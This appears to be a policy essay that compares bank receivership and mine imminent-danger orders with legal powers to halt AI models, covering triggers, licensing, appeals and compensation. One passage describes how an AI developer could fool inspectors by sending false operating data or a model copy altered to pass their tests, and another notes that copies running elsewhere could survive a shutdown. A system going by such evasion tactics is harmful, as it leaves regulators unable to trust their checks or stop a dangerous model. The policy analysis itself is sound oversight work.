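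Anyone with a claim for money must first file it with the receiver, which normally has 180 days to decide before the claimant can sue. SVB's parent company filed for bankruptcy a week after the closure and later sued the FDIC over about $1.9 billion it had kept in the bank. The suit was about who should get the money, and winning it could not give the old managers their jobs back.

A halt order leaves an AI company's managers in charge and relies on getting them to comply. Receivership takes away their authority, so their refusal matters only if the staff still follow them. In the hypothetical case at the start, if a statute let a regulator appoint a receiver in one hour and the engineers obeyed the receiver, the model would stop after 1.5 hours instead of 78.5.

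### The imminent-danger order at a mine

Inspectors from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the US Labor Department, can act even faster. Section 107(a) of the Mine Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining*, requires an inspector who finds an imminent danger to work out how far it extends and order the operator to withdraw everyone from that area, except people needed to fix the problem. The inspector's signed, written order describes the danger and the area, and remains in force until an inspector decides the danger is gone.

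The legal test is whether a condition or practice "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" before anyone can correct it. Under an appeals court decision on Justia, the practical question is whether someone would be likely to get hurt if normal mining continued in the meantime. An inspector doesn't have to wait for an accident or show that the operator broke a rule.

Many of these closures are short. At a West Virginia coal mine, an inspector issued an order at 8:21 a.m. and the operator had fixed the hazard by 8:45, according to Ezel's *FMSHRC Commission decision Docket WEVA 89-192*, a page on a website that summarises mine-safety rulings.

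The operator has 30 days to contest the order before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC), an independent body, and can then appeal to a federal court. Neither may suspend an imminent-danger order while the case is pending. At the hearing the government has to prove its case, but FMSHRC decides only whether the inspector abused their discretion, so it can uphold a reasonable decision made in a hurry even if later tests find less danger.

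In 1980, Judge Huyett rejected the argument that shutting a business before hearing its owner is unconstitutional. His ruling, *Findings of Fact, Discussion, Conclusions of Law, and Order*, concerned similar mine orders. He accepted that a closure can do serious economic harm, but gave more weight to miners' safety and to the full hearing available afterwards. He also noted that the safety rules were detailed, which made mistakes less likely. An AI law that is vague about what justifies a shutdown would be harder to defend on that ground.

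### Operators who carried on mining

An operator who knowingly refuses a withdrawal order commits a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Willful Violation Of A Mandatory Health Or Safety Standard Or Withdrawal Order*. A first conviction can bring a year in prison and a fine of $250,000. Directors, officers and agents who knowingly take part are personally liable. Under a provision quoted by the FMSHRC (2007), the operator must also pay the miners it should have withdrawn double their normal wages for as long as it disobeys the order. This gives a large workforce a reason to report its employer.

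But section 107(a) gives inspectors no power to remove people by force or switch off machines. If the operator refuses, the Labor Department has to ask a federal judge for an injunction. The partners in Huyett's case, who mined coal in Pennsylvania without employees, ignored withdrawal orders from March 20, 1979, and turned an inspector away ten days later. They were still extracting coal when the case came to trial eleven months after the first order. Inspectors had issued those orders because the partners failed to correct earlier violations, so the danger was probably less urgent than section 107(a) requires.

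Courts can move much faster when the facts are alarming. By September 2023, the owner of a Colorado gravel mine had refused safety training, injured a worker and reportedly threatened to shoot federal inspectors. Two days after news of the Labor Department's lawsuit appeared, a judge ordered him to stay away, according to Law360's *Secretary of Labor v. Duckels Construction Inc. et al* (2023).

Managers at the Sugar Camp coal complex in Illinois secretly disobeyed an order. Workers accidentally started an underground fire there in August 2021, and the managers kept miners at work for parts of three shifts without telling MSHA. An anonymous tip reached the agency on the morning of August 14, and within about two and a half hours an inspector ordered an evacuation under section 103(k), a related power to control a mine after an accident. MSHA's *Mine Citation/Order* (2021) records that two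 miners stayed underground until 1 p.m., 45 minutes after the order, because nobody had told them about it immediately.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Manager of Illinois Mine Pleads Guilty*, managers went back underground twice over the following days, without permission, to change conditions so that MSHA would let mining resume. Prosecutors allege that on August 15 the superintendent moved ventilation curtains to alter the air samples MSHA was using to check whether the fire was out, and that another manager did the same two days later (Parker, 2026, *Feds*). One manager pleaded guilty to conspiracy in August 2025. Four others, who are presumed innocent, were indicted in August 2026, nearly five years after the fire.

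An AI company that wanted its model back online could interfere with the evidence in the same way, by sending inspectors false operating data or a copy of the model altered to pass their tests. Officials would need their own measurements before allowing a restart.

In the hypothetical AI case, an inspector already at the site might write an order in ten minutes. If the operator obeyed, the model would stop after 40 minutes. If the operator refused and a court still took 72 hours, stopping the model would take 72 hours and 40 minutes. Giving inspectors this power would save a lot of time if the company cooperated but very little if it refused, unless inspectors could also turn the machines off themselves, as the British amendment would allow.

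### What regulators had ready, and what exists for AI

Banks need a charter to operate, and the law that lets them open also lets a regulator take control of them. Closing a mine depends more on inspection. MSHA must inspect every underground mine completely at least four times a year, and FMSHRC (2007) describes a New Mexico coal mine that gave off so much methane that it also received a spot inspection every five working days. Inspectors don't need a warrant, and their MSHA handbook has separate sections on imminent-danger orders and on operators who violate withdrawal orders.

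| | US banks | US mines | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence or regular inspection | Charter and continuous supervision | Frequent inspections without a warrant | China requires many public AI services to register before launch |
| Clear trigger | Insolvency, lack of cash or unsafe operation | Death or serious harm likely before repair | South Korea's law covers imminent harm to life or body |
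| Trained staff | Supervisors assigned to each large bank | Inspectors who know the industry | Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but can't halt them |
| Who can decide | A state commissioner | The inspector on the spot | The head of a Korean government agency |
| Review | After the closure | After the closure, with no suspension meanwhile | EU companies can go to court, but suing does not by itself suspend a Commission decision |

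China comes closest to licensing. Under rules in force since August 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and registration, and regulators can order the provider to suspend it. The rules mainly concern content and do not apply to models that a company uses only for research. The European Union requires developers to notify the Commission of their largest models and lets the Commission evaluate them, but developers do not need permission to train one.

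South Korea's trigger for an order is the most similar to the one for closing an unsafe mine, but the recipient can decline the order for good cause, and it comes from the head of an agency, who is further from the machines than an inspector would be. No country combines all five features in one system for AI.

A government could afford to staff an AI inspectorate. Ten leading developers would need 200 supervisors in total if each had as many as SVB did. Hiring them would be harder, because developers pay engineers far more than governments do. A licence could reduce the inspectors' work by requiring each company to keep a current list of its sites, name the people who can stop each model and practise shutdowns in front of inspectors.

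Licensing also has drawbacks. Large developers could handle the paperwork more easily than new competitors, and a regulator might use its power over licences to punish a company for its opinions. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had used other means to punish Anthropic for its opinions. A licence that covered only the largest models, with published conditions and a right to a hearing, would reduce both problems.

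### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A bank can't easily carry on without its regulator's consent. It needs access to the payment system to move customers' money, and SVB had already failed to cover payments due through the Federal Reserve when the state closed it. An AI developer needs chips, electricity and a network connection, all of which it can buy from private companies, so taking away its licence would make its work illegal but wouldn't shut down its servers.

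Insolvency and unsafe mine conditions are also easier to establish than danger from an AI model. Regulators and managers could both see SVB's cash balance, and a mine inspector can measure methane. In June 2026, Anthropic and outside security experts disagreed with the government over whether Fable 5's jailbreak was serious. An inspector at an AI company would have to rely on tests and activity logs, and a model's danger may depend on what somebody in another country is doing with it. The mine test would work best for a system that is already attacking something.

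An order modeled on clearing a mine tunnel could stop the servers in one building but leave copies of the AI system running in ten others. Receivership suits this situation better because a receiver takes over the company's contracts and staff everywhere the law reaches. An AI developer's receiver could tell every American cloud provider hosting the model to stop it, and would be doing so as the provider's customer.

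That authority has limits abroad. SVB owned a separate bank in Britain, which the American receiver had no power to close. The Bank of England arranged its sale to HSBC for £1 on the morning of March 13. An AI developer's foreign subsidiary might keep a model running until the government there stepped in. No receiver could recall weights that the developer had published or a thief had copied.

The FDIC could also protect a failed bank's customers by moving their deposits to a replacement bank that offered the same service on Monday. But a hospital that had built its software around one AI model might need weeks to test another. Officials could require critical customers to have a second supplier ready before an emergency, so that regulators could shut down a model without having to weigh patients' safety against everyone else's.

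### Closures that turn out to be wrong

Mine inspectors sometimes make mistakes. According to an FMSHRC decision, one issued an imminent-danger order after seeing a worker drive underground vehicles too fast while leaving at the end of a shift. Ezel explains that a judge cancelled the order because the driver had already left the mine. In 1991 the Commission cancelled another order, at a Utah mine where drivers of large diesel scoops had serious blind spots. Ezel's *FMSHRC Commission decision Docket WEST 90-285-R* notes that the company had adopted lighting and traffic procedures to reduce the risk.

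The company that runs the Sugar Camp mine had been through a false alarm. A doctor reported that a sick miner had carbon monoxide poisoning. An inspector closed the affected area that night, found no raised gas levels and let mining resume, although a suspected air compressor stayed restricted for several weeks. The Commission later cancelled the order, but a federal appeals court threw out that decision because the order had already ended, leaving nothing to decide (Justia's *Secretary of Labor v. M-Class Mining, LLC* (2021)). A short closure can end before any court rules whether it was justified.

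The Mine Act gives an operator no compensation for coal it could not dig during a mistaken closure. The operator must also pay idled miners for the rest of the shift, and up to four hours of the next, even if it wins its appeal. These losses are tolerable because mine closures usually last hours. At Anthropic's recent revenue of about $185 million a day, a mistaken halt of all its models for 18 days, the length of the June order, would cost it about $3.3 billion in revenue. A ban on temporary relief would therefore be much harsher for an AI company than for a mine operator. An AI law could keep the ban for the first two or three days and then let a judge suspend the order.

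When a bank fails, its owners receive whatever is left after its creditors are paid, which is often nothing. The FDIC estimated that SVB's failure cost the deposit insurance fund $20 billion, and other banks paid a special charge to cover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors. Owners seldom win claims that the government has taken their property. Federal officials closed Golden Pacific National Bank in New York in 1985, and its shareholders demanded compensation. An appeals court rejected their claim in 1994, partly because they had chosen to enter the industry knowing that the government could take over a failing bank.

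AI developers have not accepted any such condition, so they would have a better claim to compensation than Golden Pacific's shareholders did. A licence that allowed emergency closures would weaken that claim. To be fair to companies, lawmakers could promise compensation when officials had no reasonable basis for a closure, with the money coming from a fund that all licensed developers pay into. Inspectors would then have less reason to hesitate over the cost of an honest mistake.
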